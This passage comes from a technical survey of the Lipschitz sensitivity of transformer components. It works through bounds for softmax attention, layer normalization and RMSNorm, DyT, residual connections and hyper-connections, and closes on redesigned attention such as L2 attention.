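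Rearranging gives (pᵢ − σ)yᵢ = m pᵢ. A standard theorem on eigenvalues places σ between p₂ and p₁. With signs chosen so that m and y₁ are positive, all other entries of y are therefore negative or zero, and their sizes add up to y₁. They can lower the average m by at most p₂y₁, so m ≥ (p₁ − p₂)y₁. The equation for the largest weight then gives σ = p₁(1 − m/y₁) ≤ p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). (When p₁ = p₂ = σ, the bound holds immediately.)

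The formula is close to the exact norm for very different rows:

| Attention weights in the row | p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) | Exact norm |
|---|---|---|
| ½ and ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 | 0.382 | 0.367 |
| 0.5, 0.25 and twenty-five weights of 0.01 | 0.375 | 0.348 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 100 equal weights | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The softmax is most sensitive when two tokens share the attention equally. Once one token has nearly all the weight, a small change in its score barely changes the weights, and the norm of the softmax's Jacobian goes to zero. When attention is spread evenly over many tokens, each weight is tiny and can change only slowly. Yudin and colleagues compared the formula with exact norms in selected heads of ViT-L, a large vision transformer, on 1,000 images, and the ratio stayed close to 1.

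The formula never exceeds ½, so the softmax is ½-Lipschitz in Euclidean norm. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that ½ is the exact constant in every p-norm. He first shows that the absolute entries in row i of the Jacobian sum to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most ½ and reaches ½ when pᵢ = ½. The largest such sum is the Jacobian's norm for p = ∞ and, because the matrix is symmetric, also for p = 1. An interpolation inequality then extends the bound to every p in between.

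For p = 1 and p = ∞, the softmax attains its Lipschitz constant of ½ whenever one weight is exactly ½. For values of p in between, with more than two tokens, it only approaches that constant. Attaining it would require two weights of ½ and zeros everywhere else, but a softmax never outputs an exact zero. Nair points out that Yudin and colleagues used such a row as their example of equality.

Trained models come very close to the limit of ½. Nair added small random changes to the attention scores of the language models GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts from each of two question sets. The largest ratios of output change to input change were 0.4999 and 0.4995. A ratio that high requires an attention weight within about 0.02 of ½, so some real attention rows are far from both extremes.

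These are maxima over a huge number of rows, so they don't measure a typical one. They may also come mostly from short rows. In a masked model, the second token has only two weights, and a random change to two scores is often close to the most sensitive direction, while a random change to hundreds of scores almost never is.

### A bound based on the attention matrix

Yudin and colleagues use the softmax Jacobian to bound the local constant of one attention head:

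‖J(X)‖ ≤ ‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖² ‖A‖ maxᵢ σᵢ).

Here J(X) is the head's Jacobian at the input X, ‖X‖ is the spectral norm of the full token matrix, and σᵢ is the norm of the softmax Jacobian for row i. The first term accounts for changes in the values. The second accounts for changes in the attention weights, with a factor of 2 because each token acts as both query and key. The bound for several heads is the sum of the bounds for the individual heads.

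Since ‖X‖² is at most nR², the bound takes quite different forms for different attention patterns. The table again assumes ‖V‖ = 1.

| Attention pattern | ‖P‖ | Largest σᵢ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in every row | 1 | 1/n | at most 1 + 2S |
| Each token attends almost only to itself | about 1 | about 0 | about 1 |
| All tokens attend almost only to one token | about √n | about 0 | about √n |
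| One row has two equal weights of almost ½ | at most √n | about ½ | at most √n + nS |

Yudin and colleagues conclude that the local constant should be small when attention is close to uniform or when each row has one dominant weight. The second condition is not enough if the same token dominates many rows. The softmax term is then close to zero, but ‖P‖ stays large. The layer is insensitive to changes in its scores, but it still passes any change in that token on to the output of every row the token dominates.

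In the worst case, this bound grows faster with n than Castin and colleagues' bound. With S = 1 and σᵢ = ½, it can be 110 for 100 tokens and 10,100 for 10,000 tokens, compared with 25 and 245 for the √n bound with n + 1. This is partly because ‖X‖² depends on all the tokens together and grows like n when they point in similar directions. The maximum over rows also loosens the bound, because a single row with a near tie determines the factor for the whole sequence.

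The bound by Yudin and colleagues can still be smaller on actual inputs. For 196 tokens of length R, ‖X‖² can be anywhere from R² to 196R², depending on how spread out their directions are, and σᵢ is often well below ½. Yudin and colleagues compared bounds for every head and layer of ViT-L on 5,000 ImageNet images, with 196 tokens per image, and found theirs the tightest by a considerable margin. The comparison included the bound behind SpecFormer, a training method for robustness. That bound grows like n³ for tokens of fixed length. The comparison also used the published 4n + 1 form of the bound by Castin and colleagues. The n + 1 form is up to half as large, so using it would narrow the gap.

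They also derive a version in terms of R alone, ‖V‖(√n + 2√n ‖A‖R²), which also grows like √n. It improves on the published 4n + 1 bound but is larger than the n + 1 form once S exceeds about 0.45, and S is far above that in BERT and GPT-2.

The softmax norms also limit how strongly the output can respond to changes in the query and key matrices during training. Yudin and colleagues show that this response is at most proportional to ‖X‖³ times the largest σᵢ. The gradients for these two matrices can therefore become very small if every row of attention weights is nearly uniform or has one dominant weight. The bound for the value matrix does not include σᵢ. Methods that make attention less sensitive by controlling its weights, such as their regularizer JaSMin, could also slow learning in the queries and keys if they push σᵢ towards zero.

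## What does normalization do to sensitivity?

Normalization limits the length of the tokens that enter attention. It also damps changes to tokens whose entries vary widely and amplifies changes to tokens whose entries are nearly equal.

### The range of the output

For a token x with d entries and mean μ, layer normalization computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ x̂ + β, with x̂ = (x − μ)/σ and σ = √(variance of the entries + ε).

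Here γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The small constant ε, often 10⁻⁵, prevents division by zero.

The squared entries of x̂ average at most 1, so x̂ lies in a ball of radius √d. The scale γ stretches this ball into an ellipsoid and the shift β moves its centre, which together set the token radius R. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) gives a simple bound, R ≤ √d (max|γ| + max|β|). This bound can far exceed actual token lengths. If all entries of γ are 1, raising one of them to 10 increases the bound almost tenfold, but a token only gets that long if nearly all its variation is in that entry.

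Normalization removes the effect of the incoming token's scale. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) gives the example of (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), which have the same normalized output apart from the tiny effect of ε.

### The slope of layer normalization

Suppose x moves by a small vector v. Subtracting the mean removes the part of v that raises all entries equally. The divisor σ changes by x̂·v/d, so the quotient rule gives the Jacobian

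J = (1/σ) diag(γ) (I − 11ᵀ/d − x̂x̂ᵀ/d),

where 1 in the second term is a column of ones and x̂ is written as a column.

The matrix in brackets shrinks two directions. Raising all entries equally has no effect on the output, and scaling their deviations from the mean has almost none, because the matrix multiplies those deviations by ε/σ². It leaves every direction perpendicular to both unchanged. Such a direction always exists when the token has three or more entries, so without the learned scale γ the local Lipschitz constant is exactly 1/σ. With the scale, it is at most max|γ|/σ.

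| Standard deviation of the token's entries | Slope for γ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 95 |
| 0.001 | 302 |
| 0 | 316 |

Since σ is never below √ε, layer normalization has a global Lipschitz bound of max|γ|/√ε, or about 316 for γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵. If the entries of γ are equal, this bound is the exact constant, reached at any token whose entries are all equal. If they differ, the exact constant can be lower, but it is at least √(1 − 1/d) times the bound, a difference of less than 0.1% for d = 768. Kim and colleagues had already proved a looser bound in an appendix.

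With ε = 0, layer normalization has no finite Lipschitz constant. The token (5 + t, 5, 5 − t) normalizes to (1.22, 0, −1.22) for every positive t, however small, and to (−1.22, 0, 1.22) for every negative t. The output jumps as t passes through zero, so the map is discontinuous at (5, 5, 5). *LipsFormer* (2023) refers to this version when it calls layer normalization non-Lipschitz, and for this reason replaces it with CenterNorm, which avoids the division. A larger ε would also lower the constant, to 10 for ε = 0.01, but tokens with a standard deviation well below √ε would then barely be normalized.

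Because the slope is 1/σ, the effect of a change depends on its size relative to σ. Adding 1 to an entry of a token with standard deviation 100 has the same effect as adding 0.01 to the same entry after dividing the whole token by 100. A token with a small standard deviation is therefore much more sensitive to a disturbance of fixed size, but not to one that scales with the token.

Buehlmaier measured this effect on a whole block, with attention and a feed-forward layer, in a small transformer (width 32, 16 tokens) that applies one block repeatedly. Starting from a state that further repetitions left unchanged, Buehlmaier multiplied the input to the normalization by factors as small as 0.003. The local Lipschitz constant of the block's update ranged from 0.24 to 981, but its product with the smallest standard deviation of any token stayed between 2.2 and 4.2. The 1/σ law therefore held approximately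 for this whole block.

Disturbances added to the shrunken state grew up to 147-fold over the next eight repetitions, although every disturbed run that Buehlmaier tested eventually returned to the same resting state. The model also adds its original input back at each repetition. When that input kept its natural size and only the state shrank, the local Lipschitz constant levelled off near 4, because the sum of the two could no longer become nearly constant.

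### RMSNorm and its scale

RMSNorm divides by r = √(mean of the squared entries + ε) and doesn't subtract the mean. The same steps give

J = (1/r) diag(γ) (I − xxᵀ/(d r²)).

RMSNorm's slope is at most max|γ|/r, and its global Lipschitz constant is exactly max|γ|/√ε, which it attains at the zero token. Layer normalization and RMSNorm are therefore steepest at different tokens. At a token with every entry equal to 100, layer normalization reaches its maximum slope of 316, while RMSNorm has a slope of 0.01.

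The constant also depends on where ε is added. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) lists a constant for RMSNorm that is √d times as large, or about 8,760 for d = 768 and ε = 10⁻⁵. Its formula adds ε to the sum of the squares rather than to their mean, so ε has much less effect.

Castin and colleagues point out that the scale of RMSNorm can move into the attention weights. If ε is negligible, a normalized token is √d u diag(γ), where u is the original token divided by its length. Substituting this into the attention formula gives ordinary attention on the unit vectors u, with the new matrices

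A′ = d diag(γ) A diag(γ) and V′ = √d diag(γ) V.

The token radius is now 1, so the product S = ‖A‖R² from the attention bounds becomes ‖A′‖, which can be much smaller than the value obtained by treating the scale as part of the tokens. For example, with d = 2, γ = (10, 1) and a diagonal A with entries 0.01 and 1, treating the scale as part of the tokens gives R² = 200 and ‖A‖ = 1, so S = 200. After absorption, A′ is diagonal with both entries equal to 2, so S = 2. The first value is larger because it combines the longest possible token, which lies along the first axis, with the most sensitive direction of A, which lies along the second.

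Layer normalization's scale γ can be absorbed into the projection weights in the same way. The shift β adds a bias to the queries and a constant to the output, while the bias it adds to the keys cancels in the softmax.

Setting R = 1 in Castin and colleagues' attention bound accounts for attention but not RMSNorm, although they present it as a simple way to bound the two together. Dividing a token by its length has a slope of 1/|x|, which grows without limit as |x| approaches zero, so the combined bound also needs ε and the normalization's own Lipschitz constant.

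### Normalization followed by attention

When ε > 0, normalization followed by dot-product attention is globally Lipschitz for any fixed sequence length. Normalization has a finite Lipschitz constant and maps every token into a ball of radius R, where attention also has a finite constant. The product of the two constants bounds the constant of the composition. Normalization acts on each token separately, so its Lipschitz constant in the Frobenius norm equals its constant for a single token.

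For 100 tokens with ‖V‖ = 1 and S = 10, the published attention bound is 347. Normalization with γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵ multiplies this by 316, giving a combined bound of about 110,000. With S = 100, which is closer to what Castin and colleagues found in trained language models, the combined bound is about 1.1 million. If 110,000 were the bound for a whole classifier, a margin of 2 would certify a radius of 0.000013.

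The choice of norm changes the overall bound but not the factor of 316. Emadi measures the largest change in any single token, which removes the dependence on sequence length. For one head, with the query and key matrices merged into A, the attention bound becomes ‖V‖(1 + 2S), which is 21 here. Multiplying this by 316 gives an overall bound of about 6,600.

The true Lipschitz constant of this layer lies between about 3,100 and 110,000, so the worst case is bad even if the product overstates it. The lower bound comes from an example. Let A be the identity matrix times 10/768, let V be the identity, and take one token with all entries equal. The other 99 tokens normalize to vectors of length 27.7, about half of them along some direction u and half along −u. The first token normalizes to zero, so it attends evenly to all the tokens and its output is close to zero. If it moves by 0.01 along u,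 its normalized value moves by about 3.1. That is enough for attention to favour the tokens along u, and the output moves by about 22. The slope at the starting point is about 3,100.

A constant token is far from an ordinary one. A token with 768 entries and a standard deviation of 1 has to move a Euclidean distance of 27.7 to become constant. Moving it by 1 lowers the standard deviation by at most 0.036. If all tokens start with a standard deviation of at least 1, the slope of normalization stays below 1.04 throughout a neighbourhood of radius 1, and the combined bound there is about 360 instead of 110,000. Tokens with a moderately small standard deviation are a more plausible concern than constant ones. A standard deviation of 0.02 already gives a slope of 49.

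The global constant thus depends mostly on ε, which engineers choose for numerical stability, and on tokens that a trained network may never produce. A certificate based on the spread of the actual tokens can give a much tighter bound, but it must also prove that no allowed perturbation makes any of them nearly constant.

### Normalizing queries and keys, and capping scores

Some transformers also control the attention scores directly through query-key normalization, which normalizes every query and key before their dot product. Newhouse and colleagues, who cite Henry and colleagues (2020) and Dehghani and colleagues (2023) for the method, describe it as a patch for attention scores that explode during large training runs. If queries and keys have 64 entries and the learned scale is 1, each has length at most 8. Their dot product then lies between −64 and 64, and dividing it by √64 gives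 a score between −8 and 8, whatever the size of the tokens or weight matrices.

Tanh capping replaces a score s with c tanh(s/c), which lies between −c and c. With c = 50, a score of 10 becomes 9.9 and a score of 500 becomes 50.

If scores stay between −B and B, the total attention that any token receives is also at most e^(2B), as in the earlier bound for very long sequences. This limit is useful only when B is small, since it is 7.4 for B = 1 and 8.9 million for B = 8.

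Bounded scores are not enough for a global Lipschitz constant, because the values can still be arbitrarily large. In the earlier example with one-dimensional tokens 0, t and −t, and query, key and value weights of 1, the first token's scores are all zero. Tanh has a slope of 1 at zero, so capping the scores does not change the slope of the first output with respect to the first token. That slope is still 2t²/3 + 1/3, which grows without bound as t increases.

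With query-key normalization, the far tokens have keys of almost exactly 1 and −1, so the scores no longer grow with t. But the query starts at zero, where RMSNorm is steepest, with a slope of 316. (Layer normalization would map any single number to zero before adding its learned shift.) A small change in the query token therefore quickly moves attention weight between values 2t apart, and the output's slope is about 211t.

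| t | Slope at 0, plain or capped scores | Slope at 0, normalized queries and keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 211 |
| 10 | 67 | 2,109 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 21,082 |
| 1,000 | 666,667 | 210,819 |

Query-key normalization reduces the growth from t² to t, but the slope remains unbounded. For t below about 316, it makes attention steeper at this input. With ε = 0, the output would jump as the query passed through zero, so attention would have no finite Lipschitz constant even on bounded inputs. Newhouse and colleagues note that the official LipsFormer code sets ε to 0 in this step, which may rule out any Lipschitz bound.

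In a pre-norm transformer the values are bounded anyway, because the tokens pass through normalization before attention.

### Replacing normalization with a bounded function

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, proposed removing the division by a token's own spread. They had noticed, as *SCALAR* (2025) recounts, that layer normalization in trained transformers often maps inputs to outputs along an S-shaped curve like tanh, especially in deeper layers. Their replacement, Dynamic Tanh or DyT, applies such a curve directly:

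DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β,

where α is a single learned number. A later variant called Derf, from *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025), uses erf(αx + s), another S-shaped curve, with a learned offset s. That paper reports better results than layer normalization, RMSNorm and DyT on images, speech and DNA sequences.

Each output entry of DyT depends on only one input entry, so its Jacobian is diagonal, with entries γᵢ α (1 − tanh²(αxᵢ)). DyT is steepest at xᵢ = 0.

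| Function, with γ = 1 | Global Lipschitz constant | Range of each entry before the shift β |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization, ε = 10⁻⁵, d = 768 | 316 | about −27.7 to 27.7 |
| DyT | α | −1 to 1 |
| Derf | 1.13 α | −1 to 1 |

Before the shift, a DyT output has length at most √d, the same limit as for layer normalization, so the attention bounds don't change. With α = 0.5, the combined bound from the earlier example falls from 110,000 to 0.5 × 347, or about 174.

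For large tokens, however, DyT damps changes less than layer normalization does. If the entries of a token have a standard deviation σ of 100, layer normalization has a slope of at most 0.01. DyT's slope is almost zero for most entries, but a few of the 768 will lie near zero, where the slope is still close to 0.5. Averaged over normally distributed entries, the squared slope is about 0.0027 for DyT and 0.0001 for layer normalization. DyT's average squared slope shrinks like 1/σ because the share of entries near zero does, whereas layer normalization's shrinks like 1/σ².

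*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) shows that this difference builds up with depth. In a pre-norm transformer with random weights, the variance of the tokens grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks b. The squared Jacobian, averaged over its entries and over random weights, then grows at block b by a factor of about 1 + c/b with layer normalization and 1 + c/√b with DyT or Derf, for some constant c. Over many blocks, it grows as a power of b with layer normalization and like exp(2c√b) with DyT or Derf. If c were 0.1 in both cases, 100 blocks would multiply the squared Jacobian by about 1.7 with layer normalization and 6.3 with DyT or Derf.

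Alekseev's theory assumes nearly uniform attention and tokens of equal length at equal pairwise angles, but its predictions were typically within 25% of the values measured in the middle and deep layers of a 128-block vision transformer on real images, for both layer normalization and Derf. In training runs, Derf models were more sensitive than layer-normalized ones to depth and to the scale of the initial weights. A smaller initial α made Derf models stable over a wider range of learning rates and depths. This fits the theory, since a smaller α amplifies less.

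So DyT can amplify more on average than layer normalization in a deep network, even though its Lipschitz constant is far smaller. Layer normalization's constant of 316 applies to a nearly constant token, while Alekseev's averages describe the large tokens that accumulate in deep layers. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) also argues that DyT does not control how the variance grows with depth, and proposes a tanh whose input range depends on each token's statistics. That makes the slope depend on the token again, as in layer normalization.

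How much DyT damps changes in a trained model depends partly on how many of its inputs reach the flat part of the curve. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) reports that in GPT-2-style models, 49% of the inputs to DyT lay in the flat part (|αx| above 2) after training on 1 million tokens, compared with 23% after 118 million. An input in that part passes on at most about 7% of the change that an input at zero would.

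Verma argues that this flattening restricts what a model can learn, which helps when the model would otherwise memorize a small dataset and hurts when data is plentiful. In models with 64 million parameters, DyT lowered the loss on held-out text by 27.3% after training on 1 million tokens and raised it by 18.8% after 118 million. These losses measure how well the models predict text, so they don't show whether a trained DyT model is more or less sensitive overall than one with layer normalization. Even the largest dataset was small for models of this size, so the pattern may not hold for fully trained models.

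## What do residual connections do to sensitivity?

With a residual connection, a change in the input reaches the output both directly and through the layer. Call the layer, together with its normalization, a branch f. If f has Lipschitz constant c, then for any inputs x and y

‖x + f(x) − y − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x − y‖.

If each residual branch has a Lipschitz constant of at most c, the bound after N branches is (1 + c)ᴺ. A transformer with 12 blocks has 24 branches, two per block, so its bound is 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, when c = 1 and about 9.8 when c = 0.1.

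### Weighting the branches

Dividing each branch by the number of branches removes most of this growth. For x + f(x)/24 with c = 1, each step has a bound of 1 + 1/24, and all 24 together have a bound of about 2.7. At any depth, the bound stays below eᶜ.

Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, shrink the direct route as well, using the convex combination

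(1 − 1/N) x + (1/N) f(x).

The convex combination (1 − 1/N)x + f(x)/N has a Lipschitz bound of 1 − 1/N + c/N, where c is the Lipschitz constant of f and N is the number of residual branches. When c = 1, this bound is exactly 1 at any depth. When c is larger, the product of the bounds over all N branches grows with depth but levels off. For c = 10, the product is about 2,090 with 24 branches and never exceeds e⁹, or about 8,100. A convex combination also keeps tokens inside any ball that contains both x and f(x), which helps with attention because its Lipschitz constant depends on the token radius.

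Large and colleagues wanted learning rates that work at any depth. They also prove that the network's second derivatives have bounds independent of N. They set the weights so that c is at most 1 for each branch at the start of training, but they don't enforce this afterwards.

Part of the improvement from 2.7 to 1 is just rescaling. The convex combination equals x + f(x)/(N − 1), multiplied by (N − 1)/N. If scaling a branch's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, as in a ReLU layer without biases, the (N − 1)/N factors can all move to the end of the network. For N = 24, together they multiply the final output by 0.36, which leaves the certified radius unchanged.

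### When do branches reach the worst case?

The bound of 16.8 million is exact if every branch is the identity, since x + x doubles any change. In general, a network reaches the bound only if each branch stretches the incoming change by the full factor c without changing its direction. If a branch with c = 1 instead rotates the change by a right angle, the length of the change grows by a factor of √2 rather than 2.

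| Combination, 24 branches with c = 1 | Changes in the same direction | Changes at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| x + f(x) | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| x + f(x)/24 | 2.7 | 1.02 |
| (23/24) x + (1/24) f(x) | 1 | 0.37 |

Most input changes also grow by less than the maximum. A large square matrix with independent, normally distributed entries and spectral norm 1 roughly halves the length of a typical vector and rotates it by nearly 90 degrees. If the branches had such Jacobians, a typical change would grow about 15-fold over 24 branches, and a change in the most sensitive input direction would grow more.

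Trained weights aren't random, so this calculation is only a rough guide. Newhouse and colleagues infer from the small activations in one of their trained transformers that it operates far from its worst case. This evidence is indirect, because a function can have small outputs and still be steep.

### The lower limit on sensitivity

If c is below 1, a residual connection also prevents distances from shrinking too far. The branch can cancel at most a fraction c of the direct change, so

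‖x + f(x) − y − f(y)‖ ≥ (1 − c) ‖x − y‖.

Two different inputs therefore always have different outputs. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) uses this inequality to show that the inverse map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 − c).

Kim and colleagues describe how to compute the inverse, which recovers the x that produced an output z. The method starts with any guess x and repeatedly replaces it with z − f(x). Each round multiplies the error by at most c. For f(x) = x/2 and z = 3, starting at 3 gives 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and 2.06, which approach the answer, 2. Applying the procedure one layer at a time inverts a whole stack.

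With c = 0.1, 24 residual branches preserve at least 8% of the distance between any two inputs. With c = 0.5 the guarantee falls to 0.000006%, and with c = 1 it disappears, because if f(x) = −x then x + f(x) is always zero. Having c < 1 is sufficient for x + f(x) to be invertible but not necessary, since f(x) = 5x gives 6x, which is also invertible. Ordinary transformers don't guarantee c < 1. The pre-norm attention layer in the previous section had a constant of at least 3,100, although the slope near typical tokens can be far lower.

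### Attention without residual connections

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that a stack of attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward layers can make all tokens converge to the same vector extremely quickly. They call this rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1.

The argument splits each token into a vector common to all tokens and the token's own deviation from it. Let r be the size of the deviations. The score of tokens i and j then consists of four products:

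- Two of them don't involve j's deviation. They add the same amount to every score in row i, so the softmax ignores them.
- The product of the common vector with j's deviation is the same in every row, so it gives all rows the same attention weights.
- The product of the two deviations has size r², and only this term makes the weights differ between rows.

Each token's output is an average taken with that token's own attention weights. Because the weights sum to 1, the vector common to all tokens is changed only by the value matrix. Two outputs can differ only because their weights, which differ by about r², multiply deviations of size r, so the new deviations have size r³.

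Dong and colleagues make this precise with the bound

r_L ≤ k^((3ᴸ − 1)/2) × r₀^(3ᴸ),

where r₀ and r_L are the deviations before and after L layers, and k depends on the weight matrices and the number of heads. With k = 1 and r₀ = 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three.

The bound shrinks only if k r₀² is below 1, so it guarantees nothing for widely spread tokens. Dong and colleagues still observed collapse well beyond the range their theorem covers. The argument also assumes that every token attends to the same set of tokens, so it doesn't directly apply to masked attention.

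Collapse makes attention insensitive to differences between tokens. When all tokens are identical, every attention weight is 1/n, and small changes to the tokens affect the output only through their average. If one token moves by v and another by −v, the output doesn't change to first order. A residual connection adds each token's change back to that token's output at full size.

Dong and colleagues explain the effect of residual connections by multiplying out the whole stack into a sum over paths. At each layer, a path goes either through one of the attention heads or around the layer. Only the long paths collapse, and the path that skips every layer returns the input unchanged. Collapse is therefore avoidable, most simply by setting every value matrix to zero. They leave a tight general lower bound on the deviations as an open problem.

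When c is below 1, the inequality for distances gives a partial answer. Attention and feed-forward layers both turn identical tokens into identical tokens, as does the inversion procedure, so every sequence of identical tokens is the output of another such sequence. The inequality then implies that the output's distance from the nearest sequence of identical tokens, in the Frobenius norm, is at least 1 − c times the input's distance from the nearest one. Each branch can therefore shrink the deviations to no less than 1 − c times their original size.

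Feed-forward layers can also counteract collapse. In Dong and colleagues' bound, the layers' Lipschitz constant multiplies k, so steeper layers permit slower collapse but also make the network more sensitive to disturbances. This upper bound doesn't prove that steeper layers slow the collapse.

### Pre-norm at depth

In a pre-norm transformer, each branch adds its output to a running sum. Normalization has a slope of 1/σ, so later branches become less sensitive as this sum grows.

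*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple estimate of this growth. If the layer outputs are independent random vectors of length 1 with mean zero, their squared lengths add on average, so the sum of L outputs has a length of about √L. After 100 layers the sum has a length of about 10, so another output of length 1 changes it by about a tenth of its length.

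Suppose the input token also has length 1, so that branch b receives a token of length √b and has a slope of 1/√b. If every branch returns the change in the same direction, 24 branches multiply the change by about 1,140 instead of 16.8 million. If every branch returns it at a right angle, they multiply it by exactly 5. The token also grows from length 1 to 5, so the change is no larger relative to the token than it was at the start.

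In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that this effect wastes many of the later layers in current models. They removed single layers from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models without retraining. Removing a layer after about the 18th often barely changed the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In BERT-Large, which normalizes after the addition, removing late layers did more damage than removing early ones. They found the same contrast in two small models that differed only in the placement of normalization.

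Removing a layer tests how much its output matters, which is different from how sensitive that output is to changes in the input. To look at sensitivity more directly, Sun and colleagues plotted the Jacobians of residual blocks in LLaMA2-7B, averaged over tokens, and found that they approached the identity matrix in deeper layers.

Sun and colleagues don't establish how fast the variance of the tokens grows with depth. Their abstract describes the growth as exponential, but their lemma only places it between linear and exponential. If the growth is exponential, the slopes of later branches fall so fast that the bound for the whole stack approaches a constant. For linear growth, they state a bound proportional to the number of layers L, but the product in their theorem grows like exp(2A√L) for some constant A.

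The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized tokens at layer l by 1/√l. In a model with 1 billion parameters, this scaling lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17.02 to 15.71. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it lowered the final training loss from 2.69 to 2.50.

It is less clear that LayerNorm Scaling works by making later layers more sensitive. In a model with 130 million parameters, the variance at the last layer reached about 175 without scaling and about 25 with it. Before any learned scale, the slope of normalization at that layer is therefore about 1/√175 without scaling and 1/√(25l) with it, where l is the layer's index. The slope with scaling is smaller whenever the model has more than seven layers, so later layers become more sensitive only if their weights grow. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that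 LayerNorm Scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers rather than increasing the use of later ones. Models that gained layers gradually during training used their later layers more.

Other follow-up work supports a loss of efficiency with depth but not a fixed limit on the number of useful layers. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied depth at constant width and found that deeper models had higher variance at the last layer and used their layers less effectively. But according to *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), the share of effective layers stays roughly constant as models grow. If so, a deeper model still has more effective layers in total.

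*LayerRoPE* (2026) tested models with up to 512 layers. Pre-norm models improved up to 256 layers but were worse at 512, while those with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. These comparisons come from a paper proposing a competing method, although it tuned the learning rate separately for each method and depth.

### Several residual streams

Some recent models replace the single running sum with several parallel streams. In this design, known as hyper-connections, each token has n vectors, which form the rows of a matrix X. One layer computes

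X_new = M X + b F(a X),

where a is a row of n weights that combines the streams into one input for the layer F, and b is a column of n weights that distributes its output. The n × n matrix M mixes the streams. In an ordinary residual connection, n and M are both 1.

Across many layers, the direct route is now a product of mixing matrices instead of the identity. If each matrix stretches some direction by a factor of 1.1, and these directions line up, 100 layers stretch it by a factor of almost 14,000.

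Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) prevent this in *mHC*, a paper from DeepSeek, by making M doubly stochastic, which means that its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. They call the design manifold-constrained hyper-connections. A doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Permutation matrices only reorder the streams and so preserve length, so the spectral norm of their weighted average is at most 1. Products of doubly stochastic matrices are also doubly stochastic, so this limit holds at any depth.

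For two streams, a matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) leaves their mean unchanged and multiplies their difference by 0.8, so about 1% of the difference remains after 20 steps. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proves that manifold-constrained hyper-connections act on the mean of the streams exactly as an ordinary residual network does. It also reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses them.

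Xie and colleagues measured the effect in language models with 27 billion parameters and four streams. They computed gain from the product of the mixing matrices, using the largest absolute row sum for forward signals and the largest absolute column sum for gradients. Without the constraint, the gain peaked at about 3,000, and the training loss jumped at around 12,000 steps. With it, the gain peaked at about 1.6 and training was stable.

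The gain would be 1 if the matrices were exactly doubly stochastic. Xie and colleagues approximate such matrices by rescaling the columns and then the rows, 20 times over. The rows are rescaled last, so they sum to 1, and the remaining error is in the column sums. In *mHC-lite*, Yang and Gao (2026) point out that this error can accumulate with depth. They avoid it by building each matrix directly as a weighted average of permutation matrices, and report equal or better performance.

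These gains describe only the direct route, and the layer F can also amplify changes, so they aren't Lipschitz constants of the network. Xie and colleagues keep each entry of a below 1 and each entry of b below 2, so with four streams, the length of a is below 2 and the length of b is below 4. Even with fixed weights, a layer with Lipschitz constant c could therefore add up to 8c to the bound for each step.

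The model also computes M, a and b from the token itself, so changing the input changes both the matrix and what it multiplies, as with attention weights. The mixing step may therefore not be 1-Lipschitz, even though a spectral norm of 1 ensures that mixing never lengthens the streams.

*Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another language model with several streams, addresses the amplification by F. The model computes b differently, because entries above 1 can amplify layer outputs repeatedly as they pass through successive blocks.

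## How can attention be redesigned to have a Lipschitz bound?

Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Normalizing its inputs provides one but introduces a steep slope near constant tokens. The alternative is to change the attention formula.

Sequence length n adds a separate difficulty, since the Lipschitz constant in the Frobenius norm can grow like √n. Castin and colleagues take their measurements as a sign that it is hard to design a Lipschitz-constrained attention layer independently of sequence length. Some redesigns accept the √n factor. Others limit how much weight one token can receive, or measure changes in a norm where the factor disappears.

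### L2 attention

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance. The score of tokens i and j becomes

−‖xᵢW_Q − xⱼW_K‖² / √k,

where k is again the length of the query vectors. They also set W_Q = W_K, and they multiply each head's output by W_Q W_Qᵀ / √k before the value matrix.

The squared distance between a query and a key is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product. The query's squared length is the same for every score in a row, so it doesn't affect the softmax. L2 attention is therefore dot-product attention with a penalty on long keys, and it takes little extra computation.

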